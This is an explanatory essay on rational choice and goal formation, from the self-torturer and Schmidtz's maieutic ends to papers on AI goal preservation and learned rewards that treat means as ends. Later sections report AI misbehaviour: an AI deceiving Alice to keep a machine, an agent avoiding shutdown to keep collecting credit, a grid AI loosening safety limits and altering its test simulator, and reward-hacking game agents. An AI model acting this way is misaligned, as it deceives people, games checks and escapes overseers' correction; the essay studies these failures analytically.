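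Suppose each cigarette gives a smoker 1 unit of utility and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of cancer. If cancer reduces his utility by 50,000, the expected loss from one cigarette is 0.5, so he smokes it. After 200,000 cigarettes, or about twenty a day for 27 years, he has an 86 per cent chance of cancer. His expected loss is then about 43,000, compared with the 200,000 he gains from smoking. If cancer instead reduces his utility by 200,000, the expected loss from each cigarette is 2, so he never smokes.

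Tenenbaum and Raffman think that someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then stops, to avoid endangering her life too much, can be perfectly rational. They think the same of a parent who skips the child seat for one short trip.

The maximiser can answer that the smoker's two judgements conflict. If pleasures and risks simply add up, anyone for whom one cigarette is worth its risk would also gain on balance from a lifetime of smoking. If the smoker is sure she wouldn't, she must be giving too little weight to the risk of a single cigarette. That is plausible, since people are bad at imagining a chance of 1 in 100,000. But it doesn't explain what she does wrong if she keeps both judgements, smokes ten cigarettes and stops.

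Tenenbaum and Raffman's other example is Barry, whose back pain is exactly as bad as the pain at the setting where the self-torturer ought to stop. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Surely he may accept. But if the next setting isn't worth $100,000 to the self-torturer, a maximiser with the same preferences and wealth should refuse the injection too. In the extended theory the two cases differ, because Barry faces only one offer, which doesn't threaten his chance of a relatively pain-free life. A defender of maximisation can reply that one step too many loses almost no utility near the best stopping point, so accepting would be a mistake too small for Barry to notice.

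### Is it only the paradox of the heap?

If we take one grain from a heap of sand, what remains still seems to be a heap. Repeating this step leads us to conclude that five grains are a heap, which is false. This is the *sorites* paradox, and Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that vague projects merely repeat it.

He starts with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. The shepherd reasons that one stone can't make the difference between a cairn and a pile, so he can always put off starting. In the precise version, a cairn needs 15 stones and is worth 200. Each stone takes half an hour to move, and the shepherd loses 4 because he misses an episode of his favourite television programme. He has ten hours until dark, and once he starts he can't stop before then. He should watch television for two and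 a half hours and then build, for a total of 200 − 15 × 4 = 140. If he started at once, he would move 20 stones and get only 120.

Now suppose that nobody can say exactly how many stones make a cairn. Since 20 stones are a cairn and 5 are not, there must be some number that is enough when one fewer is not, even if it is unknowable or indeterminate which. This holds even though, for any particular number, it sounds right that one stone fewer would also do. So it is false that the shepherd always does better by waiting, and expected utility theory does not imply that he should wait all day.

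Tenenbaum and Raffman anticipated the comparison in a note, answering that the self-torturer has to decide at each step whether a little more pain is worth the money, so she is not just looking for the last bearable pain. Elson accepts this description but finds a sorites in the weighing of pain against money. In his model, each setting adds 5 to the value of the money, while the total disvalue of the pain is about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting.

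| Setting | Money | Pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | −4 | 21 |
| 10 | 50 | −18 | 32 |
| 15 | 75 | −75 | 0 |
| 16 | 80 | −99 | −19 |

The total is highest at setting 10. If her utilities are vague, any setting within a certain range might be the best. She should pick one from that range, because every setting outside it is definitely not the best. She doesn't need Tenenbaum's permission to act against her preferences, because it was never true that she should prefer to go on at every step.

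Elson and Tenenbaum give the self-torturer almost the same advice, which is to stop somewhere in the middle. Elson's explanation also seems right for the shepherd, and for many people who say that one more minute can't matter. But his model assumes that the self-torturer weighs money and pain on a single scale, even if the scale is blurred. If she would really choose the extra money at every setting, her preferences go round in a circle and have no peak, not even a blurred one.

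Elson also leaves part of the puzzle unsolved. If the self-torturer can't feel the difference between two settings, it is hard to see what could justify her in refusing the money. The smoker's case involves no vagueness, because each cigarette carries an exact risk. Tenenbaum notes that he can build a very similar puzzle from repeated gambles, without relying on vague words.

### Objections to the extended theory

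Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, agrees that the self-torturer's cyclic preferences may be rational, but doubts that "good enough" is the right standard. If the self-torturer finds setting 0 satisfactory and would find setting 20 great, it is unclear why she should be free to stop at 0. Even if every setting is worse than some other one, she can sort them into categories such as terrible, satisfactory and great. Andreou proposes that the self-torturer should choose from the highest category available, which makes a bad option acceptable if every option is either bad or terrible.

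Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, replies that such categories make sense within a single end. For example, a meal at his local taqueria is pretty good, while one at a famous restaurant in Copenhagen would be superb. He doubts that anything determines an overall category for a mixture of money and pain. The self-torturer can instead revise her ends, perhaps to "a significant amount of money" and "no more than a little pain", and stop at a setting that gives her both. He suspects the two views may not differ much. Andreou's standard seems better for anyone who has formed an overall judgement. If the self-torturer thinks that setting 20 would be great and setting 0 merely tolerable, it is odd to call her rational for staying at 0.

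Andreou also questions whether a person can be rational at every moment and irrational overall. Someone can be crossing the street even if a car stops her halfway. Similarly, a would-be writer who watches television all day may be frittering away her life now, and so be irrational now. Tenenbaum answers that frittering away one's life is more like killing someone, which hasn't happened unless the victim dies. If the writer later reforms and writes the book, she wasn't frittering away her life when she watched television. Because this depends on what she does later, he thinks we can't hold her responsible for wasting her life while she watches.

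This makes it harder to see how the theory could guide anyone. Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, imagines wanting to read *War and Peace* on a beach holiday. The principle never requires him to read now, so it seems no help when he is deciding whether to read or swim. Tenenbaum replies that "do it enough times" is all the guidance there is. Someone about to skydive for the first time has to jump soon, but no theory could specify the exact moment. People who can't manage with so little guidance may need what he calls *intermediate policies*, such as writing 2,000 words a week. A stricter policy makes the project easier to finish but makes it harder to fit in other activities.

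Uncertainty causes a different problem. Brunero's *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* describes Patty, who wants her Dean's permission to hire a logician. The only method she knows would work is blackmail, which she refuses to use, so she lobbies the Dean's advisers instead. She knowingly fails to take sufficient means to her end, but she isn't irrational. Tenenbaum answers that her end is *trying* to get the hire, and lobbying is sufficient for that. Brunero objects that this would also excuse someone who could get the hire by walking to the mathematics building, but won't because of a phobia. Tenenbaum accepts part of this. If the phobia makes the building so unpleasant that the person adopts avoiding it as an end, he can't rule out that they are instrumentally rational.

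A maximiser handles Patty's case more simply. It assigns utilities to the hire and to staying honest, then multiplies each by its probability. Tenenbaum concedes that decision theory is most convincing for things like wealth, where more is usually better and the options are easy to rank. He argues that his theory can use decision theory's methods in such cases, because some ends themselves provide a ranking of the options.

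All sides agree that the self-torturer should stop somewhere in the middle, and that no utility function fits her preferences if they are really cyclic. They disagree about whether this mismatch is a fault in her or in the theory. Elson shows that we don't need cyclic preferences to explain why stopping is hard, but doesn't show that nobody has them.

An expected utility maximiser, by contrast, can't have an indeterminate end in Tenenbaum's sense. If its goals included making a cake and listening to the radio, its utility function would have to rank every combination of the two, including a flat cake at midnight after nine hours of radio. The baker can start the cake without such a ranking, and may finish it without ever forming one.

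## The surgeon and the miser: how terminal goals are acquired or kept

In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (2008) describes a teenager called Kate who wants a career of some kind but has no idea which. She settles on surgery, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Expected utility theory takes an agent's utilities as given, so it doesn't explain how she acquired this goal. Schmidtz thinks ordinary reasoning about means and ends can explain it.

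His first example is a two-mile run. If he runs just to be out running, the run is a *final end*, or terminal goal. If he runs to stay healthy, it is an instrumental end. If he runs because he wants some aerobic exercise, it is a constitutive end, since running two miles is a way of getting exercise and not a cause of it. He could ride his exercise bicycle instead, and might choose between them by asking which is easier on his knees or whether the noise would bother the neighbours.

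We can assess an instrumental or constitutive end by asking whether it serves a further end. A final end seems impossible to assess, because we don't pursue it for the sake of anything further. Schmidtz responds by proposing a fourth kind of end, the *maieutic end* (from the Greek for midwifery), which we achieve by acquiring other ends. Kate's wish to settle on a career is one example. Another is the wish for someone to love, which we achieve by coming to care about a particular person for their own sake.

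### Choosing an end and pursuing it

Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for *choosing* an end can differ from her reasons for *pursuing* it, so Kate may pursue surgery for its own sake even if she chose it in order to have a career. He gives himself as an example. He writes partly because he loves writing, but this love also helped him get a job at a research university, and he may have known that it would when he began to develop it. If he still wrote only for the sake of his career, he would have no wish to write after retiring, which he finds implausible.

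Schmidtz argues that whether the two sets of reasons match is a question about psychology, and that adopting an end often changes our attitude to it. He is answering a possible objection that the reasons must be the same, because to choose something as a final end is to judge it good in itself. A student who is unsure what to study might not yet find philosophy worthwhile in itself, but expecting to do so later gives her a reason to choose it now.

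The two kinds of further end also stop mattering in different ways. If Kate wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige and then lost interest in prestige, she would have no reason to continue. But her wish to settle on a career goes away because she has satisfied it, and her reasons for being a surgeon remain. She may still value having a career, just as Schmidtz values his car while it is safely parked, though he would try to secure it only if the brake failed on a hill.

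This answer works less well for what Schmidtz calls the overarching maieutic end, finding something to live for. A person may never finish achieving that end, so Kate might still be pursuing surgery as a means to it. Schmidtz replies that if Kate were devoted to her husband only so as to have someone to live for, his death in a car accident would put her back where she was before they met, free to look for a replacement. But she can't simply replace him, because she has come to care about him in particular.

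Grief may not show that surgery is a final end, since people can also be slow to replace something they valued only as a means. A clearer test is to offer Kate a harmless drug that would make her love accountancy as much as she now loves surgery. If surgery were only a means to having something to live for, she would have no reason to prefer one career to the other. If she refuses the drug because she wants to operate on people, and for no further reason, surgery is one of her final ends.

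### Reasons that run in a circle

Schmidtz suggests that we have reason to want something to live for because it strengthens our will to survive, and surviving lets us pursue our final ends. He accepts that this reasoning is circular, but he doesn't think the circle is vicious, because each link is a causal claim.

The process can start from a bare instinct to survive. Ulysses would plan to eat something else if he expected the Sirens to take away his taste for broccoli, but he would have himself tied to the mast if he expected them to take away his wish to live. Schmidtz compares this instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to a foundation, which a building continues to rest on.

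Kate's circle differs from the video game, where killing monsters and gaining experience were each worth only what they led to, and so were both worth nothing. Kate wants surgery for its own sake, so its value to her doesn't have to come from the rest of the circle. The circle explains why it made sense for her to acquire such an end. But it gives no reason to acquire one to someone who has no wish to survive and no other wish that could start the process, such as a wish to avoid boredom. Schmidtz concedes this, since he set out to show only that people *can* choose final ends rationally.

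Kate also has to choose between careers, any of which would satisfy her wish to settle on one. Schmidtz suggests asking how much each would give her to live for. The best choice by this test isn't necessarily the most important goal. Coaching children's football may give someone more to live for than trying to end world hunger, if the larger task overwhelms him. Kate enjoys the jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never make her feel competent. If no option stands out, she may have to pick one and hope to grow into it.

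Her satisfaction with the result doesn't prove that she chose well. Schmidtz imagines a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the ability to care about anything else. He made the right choice by his present standards, which that choice helped shape.

### The usefulness of final ends

*On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (Frankfurt, 2009) begins with the familiar view that a means gets its value from an end outside itself. Frankfurt adds that final ends are useful too. People need worthwhile things to do, and they can't have them unless they care about something for its own sake. Someone without final ends would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, and would be bored. Having a final end is therefore a means to worthwhile activity.

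So the means an end requires can be a reason to adopt that end. Frankfurt imagines someone who can do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. In a passage Schmidtz quotes, he argues that a life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied activity. Similarly, people who build model ships want a beautiful ship, but they would see little point in building one that took only a moment to assemble.

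*The Paradox of the End* draws a stranger conclusion. If the value of an end lies in giving direction to our efforts, then achieving it takes that direction away, so we should both try and not try to achieve our ends. This is a difficulty for the builder if he cares about the ship only because it keeps him busy, though he can start another. It is less of a difficulty for Kate if she wants her patients to be well, because the value of reaching that goal is different from the usefulness of having it. She would welcome a vaccine that made one of her operations unnecessary, even though she would lose some satisfying work.

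In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt holds that love is the source of terminal value, that what we love is not up to us, and that nobody can ask how to live without already caring about something. Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, answers that every inquiry has to start from some assumptions, which it may later revise. We can't make ourselves love something just by deciding to, but Moran points out that very little is under such direct control, and even getting to work in the morning isn't. So although Kate can't simply decide to love surgery, she can enrol in medical school and spend years learning to love it.

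Frankfurt also thought that caring about things unifies our desires. Moran sees why desires should not defeat one another, but doubts that they need any further unity. One person may care about winning at tennis, global warming, Schubert and John Lee Hooker, with no common theme.

### Dewey's continuum

The American philosopher John Dewey rejected dividing value into instrumental and intrinsic. He thought that means and ends form a continuum and differ only in time. What we are working towards now is an end, but once we have it, it becomes a means to something else. He also thought that we can't judge an end separately from what it takes to achieve it. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the invention of roast pork, in which people first taste it after a house burns down with pigs inside, and then keep burning down houses to get more.

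One critic replies that Dewey failed to show that the relation between means and ends is symmetrical, or that we always prize the means as much as the end. Dewey's account fits means that become part of the result, as bricks become part of a house, but not *external* means such as scaffolding, which the builders take away. The critic adds that Dewey confused a goal with the plan for achieving it, and came close to the utopian view that means must resemble their ends.

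Dewey was right that burning down a house for roast pork is a mistake, but an expected utility maximiser would not make it. If a house is worth 10 and a meal of roast pork is worth 2, burning the house for the pork leaves the maximiser with 2 instead of 10. It can want the pork for its own sake and still take the loss of the house into account. An end also does not stop being terminal because it later becomes useful. Kate's success in one operation may help her with the next, but she also wanted the first patient to live.

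### The miser

People also acquire terminal goals without choosing them. Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* is the love of money. Coins would be no more desirable than pebbles if they couldn't buy anything, yet some people come to want money for itself. Their desire to have it can become stronger than their desire to spend it, and can keep growing after they lose interest in what it buys.

Mill explained this by association. Money leads to so many pleasures that the thought of having it becomes pleasant too. He thought the same could happen with power, fame and virtue. Mill held that people desire only happiness as an end, yet some people plainly desire money or virtue for its own sake. He reconciled the two by saying that such things had become part of their happiness, which in Schmidtz's terms makes them constitutive ends. He thought we should encourage the love of virtue because it benefits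 other people, whereas the love of money often harms them.

Somebody who hoards money may instead be making a mistake. Perhaps he learned long ago that money is useful and has never worked out whether more of it would still help him. We could test this by telling him that nobody will ever accept his coins again. If he wanted them only for what they might buy, he should lose interest once he had thought about it, whereas a true miser, who values money for its own sake, might go on hoarding them.

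An ideal maximiser wouldn't become a miser in this way, since it would recalculate the value of money from what money leads to. A system that learns from rewards may be more like Mill's miser.

### Are terminal goals only the oldest ones?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that human values generally develop like this, and that the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is confused. He compares goals to genes. Evolution doesn't pass on any genes for their own sake, but suppose we called genes that rarely change "terminal", such as those for chlorophyll in plants, and called the rest "instrumental". We could correctly predict that the instrumental genes will evolve in ways that help to pass on the terminal ones. But the chlorophyll genes persist because they evolved early and many later genes depend on them, so they are hard to replace without breaking something else.

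Similarly, people start with a few early values and find strategies for satisfying them. Those strategies become fixed and lead to further strategies. On this view, calling a goal terminal means only that it came early, has power over other goals and would be hard to replace.

One objection is that instrumental goals depend on beliefs about what leads to what, as the brother's wish to give penicillin did, while terminal goals don't. This seems right, and it separates the two kinds of goal without relying on their age. A habit of eating spinach for one's health may date from early childhood and be very hard to break, yet still be instrumental.

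Other readers doubted that strategies turn into values as regularly as the analogy suggests. Many people never come to love their jobs, however long they rely on them for money. People also sometimes love an activity the first time they try it, before it has served any other goal. Kate's case requires a useful choice and also a change in her attitude, which may never happen.

Ngo doesn't think we should regret the growth of new goals, because he thinks it can produce richer values that satisfy the original ones and go far beyond them. One reader answered with the example of a small research charity that grows into a giant company and acquires new aims, such as profit, publicity and political influence. The reader suggested that if the founders could press a button to keep the organisation to its original purpose at no cost, they should. One reply is that there may be no such button, because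 a company can't hire staff without giving them some influence over its culture. But a chess program can work out a sequence of moves without starting to value each move for its own sake, and it isn't obvious why a longer plan should need new terminal goals.

The proposal to distinguish "managed" from "unmanaged" goals, mentioned in the discussion of the restaurant kitchen, was a response to Ngo. Suppose someone wants caffeine and sets out to get coffee, but the machine is broken. Her search for coffee is *managed* if her wish for caffeine can lead her to give up the search and make tea instead, and *unmanaged* if the search continues regardless. The miser's love of money started as a managed goal and became unmanaged.

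This is a useful description of how much control one goal has over another, but it doesn't replace the older distinction. If a woman on a diet loves chocolate for its own sake, eating it is one of her terminal goals, even if she keeps that desire under strict control.

### When a maximiser would change its goals

An expected utility maximiser that can rewrite its own utility function evaluates that choice, like any other, with the function it has now. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of a paperclip maximiser that considers switching to thumbtacks. It compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its present goal almost always leads to more. If it did switch, its later self would rate the resulting thumbtacks highly, but that doesn't affect the decision,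 which it makes while its goal is still paperclips.

Miller and colleagues argue, however, that an agent should change its utility function if it expects to do better by its *current* function as a result. The usual reason would be that others will treat it better. This requires the agent to care how others treat it, and others to be able to see at least part of its utility function.

They describe a game in which an AI promises to reward a woman called Alice if she is nice to it. For example, the AI might be able to make 100 paperclips by itself, or 1,000 if Alice lends it a machine. It promises to reward her afterwards, which would leave it with 200 fewer paperclips. Once it has used the machine, it would break its promise, because it would then keep 1,000 paperclips instead of 800. Alice foresees this and doesn't lend the machine.

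Now suppose the AI can add a term to its utility function that subtracts 300 if it breaks a promise.

| | Original function | New function |
|---|---|---|
| Pays Alice | 800 | 800 |
| Breaks its promise | 1,000 | 1,000 − 300 = 700 |
| What it will do | Break its promise | Pay |
| What Alice does if she can see the function | Keeps the machine | Lends the machine |
| Paperclips it ends up with | 100 | 800 |

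The original function counts only paperclips, and 800 is more than 100, so the AI makes the change.

The AI could do even better by keeping its old goal and deceiving Alice. If a bare promise has a probability *r* of fooling her, making one and later breaking it yields an average of 100 + 900 × *r* paperclips, which is more than 800 if *r* is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent. An AI powerful enough to take the machine would not need Alice's trust, and Miller and colleagues expect such an agent to keep its goals.

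Concern for its reputation can sometimes give an agent reason to be honest without any change in its goals. But Miller and colleagues point out that an agent that can rewrite itself has less to lose from a bad reputation, because it can break a promise now and make itself trustworthy later. So others have less reason to rely on its concern for its reputation.

The AI's new goal has the same structure as Kate's. It chose to care about promises for the sake of paperclips, but it now cares about them for their own sake, and will keep a promise even when this means making fewer paperclips. It would not change back once it had the machine, because restoring the old function would lead it to break its promise. Under the new function, breaking the promise scores 700 and paying scores 800. So Schmidtz's distinction between choosing an end and pursuing it makes sense even for a simple maximiser. A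 person could use the same method to win the million dollars in Kavka's toxin puzzle, if she could give herself a taste for the toxin before midnight.

Miller and colleagues think that fierce competition could push this much further. An AI among thousands of rivals might repeatedly give up a little of its original goal to make others trust or fear it, until paperclips had only a small weight in its utility function. Each change would seem worthwhile according to the utility function it had at the time. An AI that could foresee the whole series of changes would begin only if the likely alternative, such as being destroyed by its rivals, was even worse for paperclips.

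### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge the idea that a rational agent will tend to keep its goals because this helps it achieve them. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, choosing ends for good reasons. Arguments for convergent instrumental goals are supposed to apply whatever the agent's ends are, so they can rely only on means-rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

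Its example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never failed to achieve it while she had it.

In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it can be instrumentally rational. He claimed that an agent that abandoned its goal would not be making a mistake about means, but he didn't predict that AI systems would abandon theirs.

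One critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it.

The paper calls this the *delay objection*. It accepts that an agent would normally be irrational to give up a means it will need, as Marian would be if she poured away her paint. But it makes an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent then fails only after the goal has gone. The critic answered that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not it still has the goal when it fails.

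Who is right depends on what a goal is. Southan defined a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. Intentions do work roughly as the paper describes, since the woman who had to widen her gate could also make her plans coherent by giving up the concrete. If an agent can always comply by dropping an intention, Ronya has done nothing wrong.

A utility function, by contrast, ranks whole outcomes, including what happens after the function has changed. If Marian values a blue wall at 10 and nothing else matters to her, then pressing the button is worth 10 and not pressing it is worth 0. An expected utility maximiser in her position would press it.

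An agent would be indifferent to changing its goal only if it judged each day by the goal it has on that day. Suppose an AI makes ten paperclips today and can choose what to want tomorrow.

| Tomorrow's goal | What there is tomorrow | Total by today's goal | Total by each day's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 10 new paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Cakes | 10 new cakes | 10 | 20 |
| Grains of sand | 1,000 grains already on the floor | 10 | 1,010 |

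An ordinary maximiser uses the first total and keeps its goal. An agent that used the second would be indifferent between paperclips and cakes, but would prefer sand to either. As one commenter pointed out, such an agent would want to replace its goals at once with ones that were very easy to satisfy.

Southan replied that the argument isn't about satisfying an agent, since abandoning a goal need not satisfy or dissatisfy anything. That may be true of an agent whose goals are intentions that it can drop. But then the paper has little bearing on expected utility maximisers, which use their current goal to judge a future in which they no longer have it. An agent that looked only one step ahead would be an exception, because each row of the table contains the same ten paperclips today.

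Southan also accepted that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons. People often resist changes to what they care about most, and an AI that resembled people might do the same. He thought this argument plausible, but it doesn't apply to a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

Both sides were discussing deliberate changes. Mill's miser never decided to love money, so he never had the chance to consider whether he would regret it. A maximiser that saw such a change coming would try to prevent it, for the same reason Marian should press the button. But a system that is still learning may acquire a new goal before it can represent the old one well enough to defend it.

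## The vegetable eater: a learning system that treats means as ends

Mill's miser came to want money for its own sake, though he had once wanted it only as a means. An AI system that learns what people want can similarly mistake their means for ends. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice's AI assistant learns her likes and dislikes from her choices. She picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case eating them is a terminal goal. Or she may dislike the taste and eat them only for her health.

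If Alice enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she only wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

Suppose ice cream gives Alice 5 units of pleasure and vegetables give her 1, but vegetables also add 6 units to the value she expects from being healthy later. She compares 5 with 1 + 6 = 7 and picks vegetables. An assistant that attributes her choice entirely to taste will conclude that she enjoys vegetables more. If a shop starts selling ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables, that ice cream will be worth 5 + 6 = 11 to her, but the assistant will keep serving vegetables.

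Alice gets less ice cream because of this mistake, but Marklund and colleagues show that in some environments, even a slight confusion of means and ends makes an agent do as badly as possible. This can happen even though the agent gets rewards for useful steps, which we might expect to make it at least go about a task as a person would.

### Blending reward and value

In the model, an agent is always in one of several *states*, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward*, r, measures how much the person wants the agent to be in a state for its own sake, so it represents her terminal goals. She prefers the policy with the highest average reward per step in the long run.

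Each state also has a value, V, as in the Bellman equation. Because the process never ends, the total future reward could be infinite, so V counts only how far each step's reward is above or below the best long-run average.

The agent doesn't know r, so it maximises an estimate, r̂. This estimate *conflates* reward and value if it is a blend of the two:

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

The weight β, which is more than 0 and at most 1, is the *degree of conflation*. If β is 1, the agent treats the value of every state as if it were the reward. (The definition also allows r̂ to differ from the blend by a constant or a positive multiple, since neither affects which policy is best.)

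### Three states

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with three states:

- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. The agent can wait there or try to move on, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability, ε.
- In the *instrumental state*, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on to the terminal state.
- In the *terminal state*, the reward is a large number, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

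Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the others. It gets −1 + 20 = 19 for every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. This is the best policy. The worst is to enter the instrumental state and stay there, which averages −1 per step.

Now suppose r̂ is correct except that it credits the instrumental state with 1 instead of −1. Under r̂, the full cycle earns 21/102 (about 0.21) per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1. Any credit above 20/101 (about 0.2) has the same effect. The brother in the penicillin example made one bad choice by counting a means twice, whereas this agent can collect the extra credit at every step forever.

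The values of the states explain why a blend leads to the same result. If we set the value of the common state at 0, the instrumental state is worth 18.6, because an agent there has avoided an average wait of 100 steps, each worth 19/102. The terminal state is worth 19.8, because an agent there gets 20 and is back in the common state one step later. The instrumental state is therefore worth almost as much as the terminal state, although its reward is the lowest of the three.

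| Degree of conflation | r̂ of instrumental state | r̂ of terminal state | Average r̂ from the full cycle | Average r̂ from staying in the instrumental state | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 | −1 |
| 1 | 18.6 | 19.8 | 0.38 | 18.6 | −1 |

The agent still behaves perfectly at 5 per cent conflation but as badly as possible at 10 per cent. The change comes at about 6 per cent.

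The paper's first theorem generalises this result. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises r̂ has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a minimum of 10 per cent, the proof requires M above 900 and ε below about 0.033, but the table shows that much less extreme values can be enough.

The agent is so sensitive because the environment prevents it from visiting the state with the highest reward often, but lets it easily remain in a state with a high value and a low reward. If ε were 0.5, so that the agent left the common state after two steps on average, trapping it would take about 63 per cent conflation. If it had to leave the instrumental state after one step, crediting that state would do no harm, because the agent could collect the credit only on its way to the terminal state.

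### How choices mislead a learner

In a common method of training AI systems, people see pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the clip they prefer from each pair. The learner assumes that each choice depends on the rewards within the two clips, plus some random error, and looks for the reward function r̂ that best fits these choices.

But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends. Someone comparing two clips of chess may prefer the one in which her opponent loses a queen, though all she wants is to win. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) therefore suppose that she adds the rewards in a clip to the value of its final state. They call this total the *bootstrapped return*.

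The second theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes what happens when people choose in this way and the learner assumes that they don't. It requires four conditions:

- Each clip shows a single step, and both clips in a pair start from the same state.
- The comparisons link all the states, directly or through others.
- The person picks the clip with the higher bootstrapped return more reliably the larger the difference is, according to a standard formula.
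- The learner has unlimited data.

Under these conditions, r̂ equals the value the person gives each state, plus a constant, so the learner has treated value entirely as reward. This holds even if her values rest on false beliefs. If Alice wrongly thought a vegetable was good for her, the learner would treat the value she gave it as reward too.

Suppose the person in the three-state model compares a step from the instrumental state to the terminal state with a step that stays in the instrumental state. The true rewards of the two end states are 21 apart, but their values are only 1.2 apart, because an agent that stays can still reach the terminal state on the next step. She therefore picks the step to the terminal state only about 77 per cent of the time, and the learner concludes that the terminal state's reward is only 1.2 higher.

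The third theorem combines the learning method with the three-state model. If the person has the correct values and the conditions on the clips hold, the agent gets a true average of −1 for any ε between 0 and 1, provided M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). If ε is 0.01, M only has to be above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learner would recover a mixture of reward and value, and the results would probably be equally bad, according to the paper.

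### A ladder, a therapist and an off switch

Something similar has happened in video games. Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and others trained agents on Atari games with reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The agent received learned reward for reaching the top of the ladder, and it stayed there indefinitely. It could collect this reward repeatedly, whereas finishing the level ended the game.

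In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without scoring in the game. Sometimes it jumped towards him and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward also gave credit for almost catching him, which they treat as a different error.

In the next example, a hypothetical AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check their locks repeatedly. Human therapists often expose a patient to the thought that triggers the habit and ask him to resist the habit, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. If the AI learned its reward from people's choices between transcripts of therapy, it might get credit each time a patient resisted for a minute. A cured patient would leave and bring no more credit. The AI could therefore keep him practising short periods of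 resistance and never move on to longer ones.

The company that sold the therapist would presumably notice and correct this. But the AI might then find another instrumental goal to repeat, and the company would have to correct that too.

In the last example, a person wants an agent to shut down, and the agent gets credit for each step towards doing so. It may stay on so that it can keep taking those steps. Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, but that seems wrong, because the agent stays on only to collect more credit. Its survival is still a means, as it was for the paperclip maximiser. The agent treats taking steps towards shutdown as the end.

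These examples make the problem plausible outside the three-state model, but the theorem about slight conflation applies only to that model. The paper leaves a more general result for later work and describes its definition as probably too strict for real systems, since a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

### Worse than acting at random

An agent that chose at random between moving and staying in the three-state model would do better than one that maximised the wrong reward. On average, it would spend 200 steps in the common state for every two in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. Its true reward would be 18 for every 203 steps, or about 0.09 per step, compared with −1 per step for the maximiser.

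In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extended their study of this contrast to agents that maximise any fixed but imperfect reward for outcomes, whatever the source of the error. They give conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. To prevent this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what she wanted.

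In one example, an AI manages the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few power cuts and for passing safety tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and the system shuts itself down. The AI loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its software still passes. An AI that did nothing, or acted at random, would leave the grid about as safe as before.

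This result covers much more than confusing means with ends, but its main theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, though not between groups. The paper proves that an imperfect reward can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount. Developers already do something like this when they stop training early or keep a new policy close to an earlier one. The paper also suggests letting the agent keep learning about people's preferences while it works.

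### The bicycle that rode in circles

Programmers knew the danger of rewarding means rather than ends long before agents learned rewards from people's choices. An agent rewarded only for completing a long task may explore for a long time before it first succeeds, so programmers often add rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*.

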